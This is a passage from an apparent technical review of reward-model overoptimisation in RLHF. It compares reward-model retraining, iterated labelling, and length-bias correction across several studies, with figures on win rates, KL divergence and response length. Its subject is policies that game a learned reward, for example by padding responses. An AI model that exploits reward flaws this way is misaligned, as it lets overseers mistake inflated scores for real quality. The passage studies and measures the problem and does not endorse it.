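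Retraining could reinforce the reward model's own mistakes. A simpler version, which retrained only the final scoring layer on the model's existing scores, lowered the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%, although it helped slightly on chat. Including the policy's activations raised the summary win rate to 81.6%. Replacing the activations with random noise made chat results worse than ordinary training, so the activations evidently carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human-style comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

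The paper argues that widening the score differences won't create false distinctions, because random errors cancel out on average. But a length bonus favours the longer response every time, so the argument doesn't cover it.

In a related approach, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the reward model a second output that learns to predict the average reward for a group of responses. This prediction serves as a reference point for separating good responses from bad ones. The improved reward model then supplies the scores for the next policy update.

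### Collecting new labels between rounds

Collecting new human comparisons solves the problem directly, because they show which of the policy's current responses people prefer. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces this practice to work from 2020 and 2022. It explains that a reward model trained on a weak model's answers has seen few good ones, so its high scores are unreliable. The survey calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow.

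Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds with simulated labels. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared responses to 1,000 instructions, a 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on these comparisons, and PPO trained a 410-million-parameter policy. Most settings used eight seeds.

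With the first-round reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, while after four rounds it stayed positive. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though this also gave it more data, which helps by itself. Fresh responses helped too, since training on only the latest comparisons, with no more data than in round one, still prevented the collapse. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setting.

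The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with an updated reward model. This fits the calculation above, in which a better reward model doesn't undo earlier damage. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama also continued from the latest policy but saw steady gains, perhaps because their KL penalty was 0.05 instead of 0.0001 and their policy had less to recover from.

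A developer with a length problem might do better to use the labels to refit the length correction than to retrain the reward model. In this experiment, a small reward model is retrained on a thousand comparisons per round. Under the assumptions used earlier, a thousand comparisons between responses that differ widely in length would be enough to estimate the error in a length coefficient with a standard error of about 0.0002 per token. That is precise enough to correct the coefficient, but it wouldn't fix any other errors in the reward model.

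### What happened to length

Among these studies, only R2M provides direct evidence on length. With Llama 3 8B and a training method similar to GRPO, responses grew from 1,899 characters to 2,186 under a frozen reward model and to 2,011 under the updated one. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. With a smaller Qwen model, responses grew from 2,218 characters to 3,174 under the frozen reward model and to 2,911 under the updated one. Huang, Xia and colleagues didn't measure how much the reward model's score rises with length when quality is equal, so the shorter responses may reflect a smaller length bonus or a stronger reward for something else.

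The LOWESS correction described earlier did better on similar measures. With nearly the same Llama model, it left responses slightly shorter than before training, and the length-controlled win rate was almost 10 points higher than with the uncorrected score. But that result came from a single offline round of DPO with a different reward model.

The other studies measured overall quality. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama reported win rates and gold scores, and capped chat responses at 106 tokens, which ruled out large increases in length. They also found that the number of distinct meanings among 20 answers fell slightly, from 11.9 with PPO to 11.3 after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues tracked the gold score, and the main results for MetaRM are win rates. Win rates and gold scores can rise whether length bias shrinks, stays the same or grows, particularly if the judge also gives higher scores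 to long answers.
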